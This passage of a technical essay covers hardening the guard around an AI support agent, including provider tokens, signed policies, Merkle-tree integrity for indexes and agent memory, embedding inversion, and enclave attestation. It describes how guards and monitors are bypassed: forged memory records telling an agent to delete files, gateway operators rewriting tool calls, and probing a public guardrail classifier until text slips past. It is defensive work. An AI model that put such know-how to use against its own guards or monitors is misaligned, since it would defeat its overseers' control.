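2. The broker sends this token to the model provider.
3. The model provider verifies the signature and compares the token's contents with a rule that the shop's administrator has set.
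4. If they match, it returns a short-lived access token.
5. The broker sends the access token with its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic support this in late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, its access tokens last at most one hour. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets administrators set a lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. An attacker in the broker can repeat the exchange for as long as they have access. Once that access ends, a copied token works only until it expires, whereas an ordinary API key would work until someone revoked it.

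The attacker might copy the identity token instead. Anthropic limits an access token to the lifetime in the rule or twice the time left on the identity token, whichever is shorter, with a minimum of one minute. If the identity token lasts an hour and the rule has the default setting, the attacker can keep access longest by waiting 30 minutes and then exchanging the identity token for an access token that lasts another hour. Access then ends at most 90 minutes after the theft, assuming Anthropic still accepts the identity token after the wait. At OpenAI, an access token never outlasts the identity token, so the limit is 60 minutes.

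Some products run the exchange for their customers. Kanoon's *OpenAI Workload Identity Federation* describes one from his employer, Aembit, which covers OpenAI and Claude and which he calls "secretless". This removes the static key, but some program still holds a usable token in plain text. Gateways can also use workload identity to authenticate their own callers. OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes this option for business customers, who can use it in place of OpenRouter's API keys, but it does not protect the keys that a gateway sends to model providers.

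### Tokens that a thief can't use alone

With request signing, the caller signs every request with a private key and never sends the key. Someone who steals a signed request can't use it to make a different one. The private key could stay in an HSM, which would give provider keys the same protection as the approval key. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer request signing for ordinary API calls. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists three methods: static keys, workload identity, and short-lived tokens for apps on Apple devices. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* rules out requests signed with SigV4, Amazon's signing scheme, even as proof of identity in the token exchange.

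OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes a setting that requires a client certificate with every request from an organisation or project, as well as the usual key or token. To present the certificate, the caller must prove during the TLS handshake that it has the matching private key, which can stay in a device. A thief who has copied only the token can't use it. xAI also accepts client certificates alongside its API keys, with one configuration for a whole team. An operator using xAI should test whether the same API key still works at the ordinary address without a certificate, because if it does, a thief could use a copied key there.

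At OpenAI, a workload can also use its certificate to obtain the access token, though OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* still describes this as a beta feature. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates* describes a similar exchange for its cloud services in general. OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately, without tying one to the other, so a stolen token works with any certificate that the project accepts, including one from another of the shop's machines. The token exchange also doesn't check revocation lists. If a certificate's private key leaks, the shop has to disable the rule that accepts the certificate as well as have the issuer revoke it.

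| Method | What an attacker in the broker can take away | How long it works afterwards | Support in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static key in a broker | The key | Until someone revokes it | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Short-lived token through workload identity | The token | Up to an hour at OpenAI; one minute to 24 hours at Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Key or token plus client certificate | The key or token, which needs an accepted certificate | Not at all without one, if the provider insists on it | OpenAI, xAI |
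| Request signing | Signed requests | Until each request expires | Not among the methods OpenAI and Anthropic document for ordinary calls |

For a shop that uses OpenAI, the best combination is a broker with short-lived tokens and a certificate whose private key is in a TPM or HSM. For a shop that uses Anthropic, the best option is a broker with short-lived tokens. In both cases, an attacker can still send requests while they control the broker, so the shop should also set a spending limit with the provider.

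Two configuration mistakes can undo all this. The first is a rule that accepts too many identities. If the worker's identity token also satisfies the rule, an attacker in the worker can do the exchange without the broker. The broker therefore needs its own identity, and the rule should accept only that one. The second mistake is not using the rule to limit what the resulting token can do. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* lets administrators restrict the token to certain permissions, while Anthropic's default gives it the same access as an API key for that workspace.

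The other mistake is to leave the old key in place. Anthropic's software libraries look for an API key in the environment before they try workload identity, and they use any key they find without a warning. The shop could believe for months that it had moved to one-hour tokens while still sending a permanent key with every request. Anthropic advises operators to remove the key from every container, build system and shell profile, check which credential the program now uses, and then revoke the old key.

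## Detecting changes to policy and indexes

The refund shop's approval key is now safe in a device, but an attacker who can raise the $200 limit doesn't need the key. With a higher limit, the signer will have the device sign a $5,000 refund. Similarly, if someone deletes a supplier contract's fingerprint from the document index, the matcher finds no match for a reply that quotes the contract, and the guard lets the reply through.

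In the divided guard, only the administration service can write to the policy. But several of LiteLLM's 2026 flaws gave attackers that kind of access, so the shop also needs a way to detect changes made by someone who has it.

### Signing the policy

The shop can treat its policy like a software release. People sign the policy on their own machines, and the guard verifies it before loading it. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that makes policy decisions for other programs, supports this. It downloads policy as a bundle, an archive of rules and data. A signed bundle also contains a signed list of its files and their hashes. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, OPA verifies the signature with a public key the operator installed separately, checks that the archive contains exactly the listed files, and compares each file's hash with the list. If any check fails, OPA keeps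 its current policy and reports an error.

OPA activates unsigned bundles unless the operator has configured verification. The sample signature in its documentation uses HS256, a form of HMAC. The shop should instead use a digital signature, such as the RS256 in the sample configuration, so that the programs that verify its policy can't also sign it.

OPA accepts only one signature per bundle, so it can't require approval from two people by itself. SUSE's policy manager for Kubernetes can, because it lets several people sign the same policy, according to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*. SUSE's *Verification configuration format* describes a setting for how many of the listed keys must match. If the shop lists three managers' keys and sets the minimum to two, any two managers can approve a policy. An OPA user would have to write a verification plug-in or keep the single key in a service that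 signs only after two people agree. Either way, each person needs their own key on their own device, because an administrator who can use two keys can approve a change alone.

For the refund shop, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Someone writes the new policy and gives it an expiry date and a version number higher than the last.
2. Two people compare it with the policy in force and sign the same bytes.
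3. The administration service offers the bundle for download. It has no signing key.
4. The decision component reads the bundle into memory once and verifies both signatures and all the hashes on that copy.
5. It refuses the bundle if the expiry date has passed or if it has already accepted the same or a higher version.
6. It records the new version number and replaces the whole policy at once.

The signer does the same for its own copy of the limit. Reading the bundle only once matters because if a program verifies a file and then reopens it to load it, an attacker can swap the file in between.

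### Old policies with valid signatures

Suppose the shop raised its limit to $10,000 in version 41 of the policy to deal with a product recall in December, then went back to $200 in version 42. Version 41 still has two genuine signatures. In a rollback attack, an attacker puts version 41 back on the download server. It passes every signature and hash check, so the $5,000 refund goes through.

OPA doesn't compare versions when it verifies a bundle. The bundle's optional revision field is a text label, such as a Git commit hash, which doesn't show which of two bundles is newer. OPA also ignores the signing time. The shop therefore has to add step 5 itself and keep the highest version number where an attacker can't reset it, such as in a TPM counter. To restore the December policy, the shop signs the old text under a new number.

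An attacker can also keep an old policy in force by blocking its replacement. If OPA can't reach the download server, it continues with the policy it has, and it can load a saved copy from disk after a restart. This keeps the service running through an outage, but it also lets someone who cuts the connection in January preserve the $10,000 limit until the policy expires. After that, the decision component refuses all refunds until it gets a new bundle, so the shop should renew the policy well before each expiry date.

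### Changes after loading

Once OPA has activated a bundle, it uses the copy in its memory, which the signature check doesn't cover. An attacker who runs code in the process can raise the limit in that copy, and an auditor who hashes the signed file on disk will find nothing wrong. Repeating the check inside the process doesn't help, because the attacker can tamper with it as with any other self-check there.

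OPA has some protection against weaker attackers because, by default, its API refuses changes to anything that came from a bundle. If a bundle claims only part of the policy data, the rest stays open to changes through the API, so the shop should make sure the refund limit is in the part the bundle claims. Restarting the decision component every night from verified files would also limit how long a change in memory lasts, provided the attacker can't get back in. The signer's separate copy of the limit is better protection because the attacker would have to change both copies.

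### Four records, one deleted

An index may change many times a day, so two people can't approve every record. Instead, the program that adds records can tag each one. Suppose the document index has four records: *A* for the supplier contract, *B* for the price list, *C* for the payroll and *D* for the lease. Each has its own tag, such as

*t*_C = HMAC(*k*, *C*)

An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have *k* deletes *C* and its tag. The guard checks the other three tags and finds them valid, because each depends on only one record. The guard will now let the payroll through.

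Counting the records would reveal this deletion, but the attacker could put a second copy of *D* in the gap. There would again be four records with valid tags.

A Merkle tree protects the set as a whole. The guard hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

*h*_AB = H(H(*A*) ‖ H(*B*))

*h*_CD = H(H(*C*) ‖ H(*D*))

root = H(*h*_AB ‖ *h*_CD)

Without *C*, the calculation becomes

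root′ = H(*h*_AB ‖ H(*D*))

With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can find a practical way to make the two roots equal. A guard that knows the correct root will therefore notice the deletion, and it will notice the second copy of *D* too. (Real systems add one prefix byte before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

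| What the attacker does | Effect on the guard | Tags on single records | Current root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes a record | The matcher looks for the wrong text | The changed record fails | No longer matches |
| Adds a record | False alarms, or a false memory for an agent | The new record fails | No longer matches |
| Deletes a record | The matcher misses a document | All remaining tags are valid | No longer matches |
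| Restores an old copy of the index | The matcher misses every document added since | All tags are valid | No longer matches |

A signed root also makes it easier to change keys. Sharma notes that replacing the HMAC key invalidates all earlier entries, so the shop would have to tag every record again. A signed root needs only one new signature.

### Finding a record and finding none

A Merkle tree lets a prover show that one record belongs to the set without revealing the others. To prove that *B* is in the index, the prover supplies H(*A*) and *h*_CD. The verifier hashes *B*, combines it with H(*A*) to get *h*_AB, combines that with *h*_CD, and compares the result with the root. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four records and 20 for a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

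Inclusion proofs suit an agent's memory, where the guard acts on the records it finds. They are less useful to the document matcher because its dangerous answer is "no match", and proofs for *A*, *B* and *D* don't show whether *C* is missing. The matcher should therefore load the whole index and compute the root itself before it answers any query. For exact fingerprints, the shop could also sort the records and use two neighbouring ones to prove that nothing lies between them. This doesn't work for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), because the matcher searches for the nearest vectors, and vectors have no such order.

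The structure that speeds up the search also needs protection. A vector database often follows links between records instead of comparing a query with all of them. An attacker who removes the links to *C* makes that record impossible to find, even though it is still stored and the root over the records is still correct. *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal AI, computes one root for its search structure and another for its data.

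### Logs that only grow

Each legitimate addition changes the root, so the guard must be able to distinguish a legitimate new root from a forged one. An append-only log makes this possible by recording every addition and deletion as a new entry. A consistency proof then shows that the current log begins with all the entries of an earlier version, in the same order. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, is simpler, but a verifier has to work through the entries one by one. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, uses a Merkle tree instead because the size of its proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

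Deleting a record then leaves a trace. *MemLineage* keeps the original entry in the log and adds a "tombstone", an entry that names the deleted record and gives the reason. *VCT* (2026), which does the same job for chat transcripts, replaces a deleted conversation's root with one that marks the deletion. The shop can raise an alarm if an unapproved tombstone appears.

Such a log doesn't prove that the data is gone. If a customer asks the shop to erase a complaint, the tombstone shows that the shop ordered the deletion, but copies may survive in embeddings, summaries or backups. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found no work that proves a deletion has reached all dependent entries and indexes.

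### Where to keep the root

None of this helps if the attacker can replace the root. If the root is in the same database as the records, someone who deletes *C* can compute root′ and store that instead. The program that maintains the index should therefore run separately from the worker and sign each root, and the matcher should get the public key through a different channel from the index.

A signature alone doesn't prevent rollback, because an older root has a valid signature too. Opal binds its two roots to a counter that only goes up and computes a tag over all three values. Each request includes the current counter value, so an old copy of the storage no longer matches. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) proposes keeping each past root with the number of entries at the time, so that a verifier can detect if a log has become shorter.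 MemLineage saves the root when the host starts and then after every *N* entries, which presumably lets an attacker delete the entries added since the last checkpoint without contradicting it.

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard signs each log entry together with the root at that point. In tests with 200 signed receipts, all 200 inclusion proofs were valid and the software rejected all 200 altered receipts. Its memory store uses database triggers that refuse commands to change or delete rows, and they blocked both commands Maxwell tried. Triggers stop a program that can only send such commands, but someone who can write to the database file can remove them. An attacker who takes over the proxy has its signing key and can write a whole new log, which can be detected only by comparing it with a root saved elsewhere.

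### What the memory-signing study tested

Leong's study of agents that accept false authority, published in August 2026 and corrected in October, shows how far tags on single records go. Its monitor checks an HMAC on each memory record before the model sees the record. The 750 rejections came from five kinds of bad record, each tried 50 times with each of three models:

- a record with a tag made with the wrong key
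- a record whose content had changed after tagging
- a genuine record 400 seconds old, when the limit was 300
- a genuine record whose one-time value the monitor had already seen
- plain text with no tag

The monitor makes these checks before calling a model, and they always give the same result for the same input. Leong therefore calls this a test of correctness, not an estimate of how the monitor would perform against an attacker who adapts. A separate set of attacks exposed a bug. The monitor accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because it calculated a negative age, which was below the limit. Leong fixed this, but the corrected version of the study comes without code or data, so others can't rerun the tests.

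Leong acknowledges that tags on single records can't reveal a silent deletion, and leaves Merkle trees out of scope. In the study's main scenario, the agent's memory contains a genuine instruction to preserve files and a forged one to delete them. The tags keep the forged instruction out. But if an attacker deleted the genuine one, the deletion would leave no record for the monitor to reject.

The two checks against replayed records don't work well for an index either. They suit messages, which a guard reads once, soon after they arrive. A fingerprint has to stay valid for months, and the matcher reads it thousands of times, so the shop can't protect it with a five-minute limit or a one-time value.

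Leong's test program submitted a string for checking and then gave the model that same string, instead of the content stored in the accepted record. The test therefore shows that the monitor rejects bad records, but not that a model would receive only verified text.

### Signed tool requests

Jamshidi and colleagues sign each tool request instead of each memory record. Their system turns a request into a manifest that lists the task, the tool, the access it needs, the policy that applies and the time. It checks the manifest against the policy, has an HSM sign it, verifies the signature before the tool runs, and adds the manifest to a log. The system relies heavily on attackers being unable to reach the signing keys. At the largest workload, one of the two keys made more than 80% of the signatures, so losing that key to an attacker would undermine most of the record.

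Written out, their three-part bound on the probability of a successful attack is

2^(−λ) + ε/*T* + 2^(−κ)

where λ and κ are the strengths of the signature and the hash, *T* is how long a manifest stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in timing. Their example uses a *T* of 300 seconds. If the clocks may be off by one second, the middle term is 0.33%, and the other two are negligible beside it. The middle term also gets smaller as *T* grows, although a longer period gives an attacker more time to reuse a captured manifest. An operator shouldn't use this formula to choose *T*, and should add a one-time value to each manifest.

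They also switched off one component at a time. Without signing, the system accepted 18.7% of bad manifests, up from 0.8%. Without the log, it accepted only 1.9%, but the completeness of the audit record fell from 99.5% to 42.3%, which fits a log's purpose of revealing problems afterwards. These figures are rough at best, because the paper's table of settings still has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs.

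The sample manifest identifies its policy only by the name "POL-03". If someone loosens the rules without changing the name, the HSM will sign manifests that comply with the looser rules. The refund shop can avoid this by including the policy bundle's hash in every approval and having the refund server reject unknown hashes. This reveals a changed file, but an attacker who has changed the limit in memory can still send the right hash.

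### What a stolen index gives away

Copying an index doesn't change its root, so comparing roots won't reveal the theft. Nobody can reverse a good hash directly, but a thief can test guesses against a stolen fingerprint. Suppose a fingerprint is the hash of a sentence offering to settle a claim, and the thief knows everything in it except the amount. If the amount is a whole number of dollars up to a million, an ordinary computer can try every possibility in about a second. Computing the fingerprints with HMAC prevents this if the thief has the database but not the key. The matcher needs the key, though, so an attacker who compromises the matcher can still test guesses.

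Embeddings can reveal the text itself. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested an attack that needs only the stolen vector and the ability to query the embedding model. One neural network guesses the text from the vector. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two vectors to improve it, up to five times. Elaasar and Lopes ran the attack on 800 short texts in each of several categories, and these are the shares it recovered exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing:

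| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the two networks for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards, which is within reach of a small company. But the texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. The health-related ones were chatbot instructions, often with repetitive wording, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once and didn't measure how often it recovered names or numbers. Passages of several hundred words are probably harder to recover exactly. An earlier test of the method in 2023 recovered 92% of 32-token texts (tokens are word fragments) in its best setting, but the texts and settings differed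 too much to compare the results directly.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the main content of a text without training a network for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several published attacks and finds that all require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. If the shop uses a commercial embedding model, anyone with an account can access it.

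Some proposed defences are weak. One multiplies each vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can simply rescale the vector to length 1. For a vector *e* and a secret positive number *s*,

*se* / |*se*| = *e* / |*e*|

so the secret disappears. Adding random noise makes recovery harder, but enough noise will also cause the matcher to miss documents.

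The shop should therefore protect an index of its contracts as carefully as the contracts themselves. In the divided guard, the worker can read the whole index. Moving the matcher and the index into a separate process that returns only "match" or "no match" would stop an attacker in the worker from copying the index. The attacker could still submit guesses one at a time, so the matcher should limit how many queries it answers.

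## Running the guard in attested hardware

An attacker who controls the host can bypass nearly everything the refund shop has built so far. If the decision component, the signer process and the program that verifies the policy's signatures run on that machine, the kernel can change their memory. An enclave prevents this. It is a region of memory, or a whole virtual machine, that the processor isolates from the host's software. The platform can also issue an attestation, a hardware-signed statement that lets the refund server check which code an enclave has loaded.

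Intel's SGX isolates part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory with keys the hypervisor never has. AWS Nitro Enclaves also isolate a virtual machine, but Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys. Nitro Enclaves protect a customer from an intruder on the customer's rented server, but not from Amazon. For this reason, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists the cloud provider among the parties that users of its Nitro-based system must trust.

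### From loading the code to sending the data

A guard can't reliably check its own code once an intruder is inside. With an enclave, the platform computes the hash, and a program on another machine compares it with the expected value. When the support agent connects to the guard, the sequence is:

1. The host loads an image, a file with the guard's program and everything it needs to run, into an enclave.
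2. The platform hashes the image. This hash is the measurement.
3. The enclave creates a key pair for its TLS connections and keeps the private key to itself.
4. The agent's side connects and sends a nonce, a random value it has never used before.
5. The enclave asks the platform for an attestation that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
6. The agent's side verifies the platform's signature and compares all three values with the ones it expects.
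7. If everything matches, it sends the customer's message.

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old attestation. The certificate hash stops it from starting a genuine enclave, passing on its attestation and then handling the connection itself. The agent's side should also refuse an enclave in debugging mode. On Nitro, such an enclave's attestation contains a measurement of all zeros.

To get the expected measurement, someone has to review the source code and build the image from it on a separate computer. If the shop copies the measurement from the machine it wants to check, the comparison proves nothing. The separate build works only if it is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same image and so the same hash.

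### Releasing a key to a measurement

A key service can also check the attestation. In AWS KMS, an administrator can give a key a condition that requires a specific measurement. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives a sample rule that lets a program decrypt data with a key only if its request includes a valid attestation with the right image hash. According to AWS, KMS also encrypts its response with a public key from the attestation, so the host that carries the response can't read it.

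The condition covers five operations, including decrypting data and generating keys, but not signing, so the shop can't use it to restrict refund signing in KMS to the measured guard. The shop could store the approval key encrypted and have the enclave decrypt it at startup. That keeps the key from the host, but the enclave then holds a copy that a flaw in the guard's code could leak. A better option is to keep the key in an HSM and release only the HSM's PIN to the enclave. An attacker on the host then has no PIN, and an attacker inside the enclave can misuse the key but can't copy it. The enclave has to encrypt its traffic to the HSM, because that traffic also passes through the host.

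KMS's default policy gives the AWS account that owns a key full access to it, including decryption without attestation. AWS suggests removing decryption from that general permission. An administrator who can edit the rule could still replace the measurement with that of their own image, so the shop should require two people for such a change, as it does for the refund limit. AWS's audit log records the measurement in each request, and the shop should set an alarm for unfamiliar ones.

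In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe key release for a whole Kubernetes cluster. A broker running in an enclave checks the requesting virtual machine's measurement and firmware version, the container image inside it, and a rule for the requested secret. By default, the secret's owner runs a separate service that verifies the attestation again and encrypts the secret for the requesting enclave, so the broker handles only ciphertext and an attacker who takes it over learns no secrets.

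Many existing key services can't encrypt a secret for an arbitrary outside key. When a customer uses such a service, the C8s broker fetches the secret in plain text and passes it on, so an attacker in the broker can read every secret handled this way. The shop should find out whether its own secrets pass through the broker in plain text.

### A relay the operator can't read

Xie and colleagues used attestation to build AEGIS, a gateway whose operator can't read or change the conversations it carries. They took a widely used open-source gateway and moved three jobs into a Nitro enclave: terminating the client's TLS connection, passing bytes to the model provider and back, and holding the list of allowed provider addresses. The host still handles authenticating callers, choosing provider accounts, billing and administration.

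The enclave makes two kinds of call to the host. The first checks whether the caller may proceed and gets the provider account to use, and the second reports how many tokens the request used. Neither has a field that could hold a network address or any part of a message. The host picks a destination by name, and the enclave looks up the address in its measured image. Several of LiteLLM's flaws let users redirect requests to a server of their choice, but in AEGIS even someone who controls the host can choose only among three approved destinations.

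The sidecar, a small program on the client's machine, verifies the enclave and sends the message and the caller's key only after every check has passed. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier attested gateways, which let the client verify a response after receiving it. By then, the gateway already has the prompt, and an agent may have acted on a tool call from the first part of a streamed response.

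They tested AEGIS against four things a malicious operator might do:

- rewrite a tool call
- replace a software package in an install command with a malicious one of similar name
- make such changes only after a trigger, so that an auditor's test requests see nothing wrong
- collect secrets from requests

All four attacks worked on an ordinary gateway. None worked on AEGIS because the host never has the text they need, so these results don't estimate a success rate. The results depend on the enclave's code doing nothing but relay, which someone has to confirm by reading the code.

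The relay has 851 lines of code, excluding its toolkit and base image. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434, because it also runs provider selection and payment logic in its enclave. To test whether 851 lines are few enough to audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, and had two coding agents look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two faults Codex missed let the host control which model a request named. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

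Finding all ten planted faults is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74% (0.05^(1/10), at 95% confidence). The people who planted the faults also knew which rules the relay was supposed to follow, and a hostile author would hide a fault more carefully. Xie and colleagues treat the result as evidence that coding agents can review such a relay, not as proof that a human audit would be complete.

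AEGIS adds little delay to ordinary requests. The median delay for a small message was 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay running unprotected. The delay grows with message size, to 52 milliseconds for 1 MB and 183 for 4 MB, because the enclave must encrypt every byte and pass it across extra hops. Opening a verified connection takes another 12 milliseconds. These figures come from a modified image connected to a local stand-in for the provider. With three real providers, median response times were between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, so a customer sending a short message wouldn't notice the relay.

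AEGIS leaves two gaps in the refund shop's protection. It stores the provider credentials on the host, which sends one to the enclave with each request, so an attacker on the host can copy them all. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the credentials under a key that only the enclave holds, but they haven't built this. AEGIS also isn't a guard, because it relays content unchanged, including a model's call for a $5,000 refund.

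### What a guard has to add

AEGIS can be small because it doesn't have to interpret messages. A guard has to parse each message, find the tool calls and extract the text, which puts code that handles untrusted input inside the enclave. A guard that only allows or blocks responses can still guarantee that any response it delivers is exactly what the provider sent. If it also removes text, such as a card number, the attestation shows only that the guard's code produced the result, and the recipient has to trust that code not to have changed anything else. The guard must also hold back a streamed response until it has checked all of it, or the agent may act on the unchecked beginning.

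The classifier is a bigger addition. Llama Guard 3, an open model for classifying unsafe text, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each. That is about five times the memory that Xie and colleagues gave the AEGIS enclave. The libraries that run the model also become part of the trusted code. Every retraining changes the measurement if the image includes the model files. If the enclave loads them later, it must first verify their hashes or a signature, because otherwise the host could supply a classifier that labels everything safe.

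A classifier of that size runs much faster on a graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory and encrypts data passing between the GPU and the main processor. According to Asad and colleagues, the main processor must support enclaves, and trust in the GPU's attestation depends on trust in the processor's. In this mode, a GPU or a partition of one belongs to a single confidential virtual machine. Several programs inside that machine can share it, but an operator that gives each container its own enclave must pay for a whole GPU or partition for each container that needs one. Much of that hardware would sit idle if the classifier handled only a few messages a minute.

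Policy updates present a choice. Asad and colleagues face a similar one with container images, which their virtual machines download after the platform has measured them, and their solutions carry over to the refund limit:

- The shop can put the policy in the image. An attestation then proves that the limit is $200, but any change to the limit produces a new measurement, and the shop has to update every program and key rule that checks it.
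- It can put the two managers' public keys in the image and let the guard load any policy they have signed. The measurement stays the same, but it proves only that the guard follows some policy those managers signed, which might be December's with its $10,000 limit.
- It can encrypt the policy and release the decryption key only to an approved measurement. This hides the policy from the host without showing anyone which policy is in force.

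The second option is the most practical for rules that change several times a year. The guard can show which policy is in force by including the policy's hash in the attestation, next to the nonce and the certificate hash. This hash is stronger evidence than one from an ordinary process, because the host can't alter the policy in the enclave's memory afterwards.

The rate limit is harder to protect, because the guard has to keep a count of the refunds it has approved. AEGIS avoids this by storing nothing between requests. Suppose the shop's enclave keeps the hourly count in its memory, and an attacker on the host restarts the enclave once a minute. Each restart resets the count to zero and allows ten more refunds of $200. That makes 600 refunds an hour, worth $120,000 instead of $2,000. The attacker could also start several copies of the enclave, each with its own count. The count therefore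 belongs somewhere the host doesn't control, such as the refund server.

| What runs in the enclave | Trusted code, besides the platform | When the measurement changes | What an attacker on the host can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A relay, as in AEGIS | 851 lines and a toolkit | When the relay's code changes | Copy provider keys; nothing checks the content |
| The decision component and the signer | A short program and a toolkit | When their code changes, if people sign the policy separately | Read conversations, fake the classifier's answers, obtain refunds within the limit |
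| The guard, with the classifier at an outside service | Parsers, the document matcher and the code that calls the service | When the guard's code changes | Block traffic and observe its size and timing |
| The whole guard, with the classifier | All of that, the model files and the libraries that run them | With each library or model update | Block traffic and observe its size and timing |

If the shop mainly wants to protect its money, it should run the decision component and the signer in an enclave. The comparison with $200 then runs where the host can't change it, and the trusted code stays short. If the shop also wants to protect customers' conversations from the host, it should run the worker in a separate enclave, so that a flaw in a neural-network library doesn't expose the approval key.

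### A guardrail with a receipt

Jin and colleagues have run a guard in an enclave for a different purpose. Their proof-of-guardrail lets an agent's developer prove to a user that a particular open-source check ran before the agent's answer was sent. The developer loads a public program containing the check into a Nitro enclave, and the platform measures it. The developer then loads their private agent, which is not measured. For each answer, the enclave obtains an attestation containing a hash of the question and the answer. The user can verify this attestation offline.

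In tests, verification detected all 10 attempts with altered guardrail code and all 200 in which someone had altered the attestation or the answer. The checks and the agent's responses took 25 to 38% longer in an enclave than outside one. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely. In one test, they averaged 2.8 seconds in the enclave (with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds) and 2.1 seconds outside. Creating an attestation took 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5.

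The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical machine for running the agent without an enclave. The difference in dollars is modest, at about $140 a month instead of $8. Jin and colleagues ran the classifier, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service rather than inside the enclave, so an attestation proves that the guard called the service, but not that the service ran the model correctly.

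Their accuracy figures matter more than the delay. Llama Guard 3 detected only 54% of the unsafe texts in their test set, so a user could receive a harmful answer along with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. A malicious developer can also keep testing against the public guardrail until something gets past it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

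The refund shop could use the same idea in place of the approval key. The enclave would put a hash of each refund call into an attestation, and the refund server would accept the call only if the attestation had the right measurement and hash. An attacker would then have no approval key to steal from the guard, though each refund would take about a tenth of a second longer. Like any other approval, each attestation should work only once.

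### A valid attestation from a compromised guard

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the shop had built its enclave image on the morning of 24 March with the poisoned version of LiteLLM, the platform would have measured that image correctly. If the shop had then put the new measurement in its KMS rule, KMS would have released the keys to the backdoor. Reproducible builds don't help, because two people who build from the same poisoned package get the same hash.

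The platform measures the guard's code only when it loads. An attacker who later exploits a parsing flaw controls the guard from inside the enclave, and every new attestation still shows the approved measurement. Hardware isolation helps this attacker a little, because security tools on the host can't inspect the enclave's memory.

The enclave depends on the host for much of its information. If it looks up the price of the coffee machine in an ordinary database on the host, the attacker can change $140 to $5,000 there, and the guard's comparison will run correctly on a false price. The attacker can also falsify the time of day if the enclave takes it from the host's clock. Information from outside needs a signature or an authenticated connection to a machine the attacker doesn't control. But AEGIS accepts any certificate for a provider's address that a public certificate authority has signed,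 so an attacker who compromises one of those authorities could still impersonate the provider.

The host can always switch the enclave off or cut its network connection. AEGIS lets the client detect a cut connection, because the client treats a response as complete only when the provider's end marker arrives. The refund server should likewise refuse any refund without an approval, so that an attacker can't get a refund through by shutting down or disconnecting the guard.

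Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. Models send their responses token by token, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed text from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. They point out that a gateway's operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper on the internet, because the operator sees every connection and can use its own provider accounts to generate examples whose text it knows. Padding each piece to a fixed length would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this. A blocked reply probably also differs from an allowed one in size or timing, so an attacker on the host might learn the guard's verdict on each message without reading it.

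### Attacks through the memory slot

All of this assumes that the hardware works as promised. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat the hardware's protections using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Memory | What the researchers achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed data in SGX enclaves; falsified attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP |
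| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted attestation keys from SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine; passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without protection |

In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker only watches memory traffic. The processor encrypts it, but on these servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees values repeat while the processor uses a key can gradually work out the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) traces the weakness to the move from PCs to servers, when Intel adopted a simpler form of encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Battering RAM goes further and redirects memory accesses. Its device behaves normally during startup and passes the checks made then, according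 to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News (2025).

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. Someone who owns the server can easily get both. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

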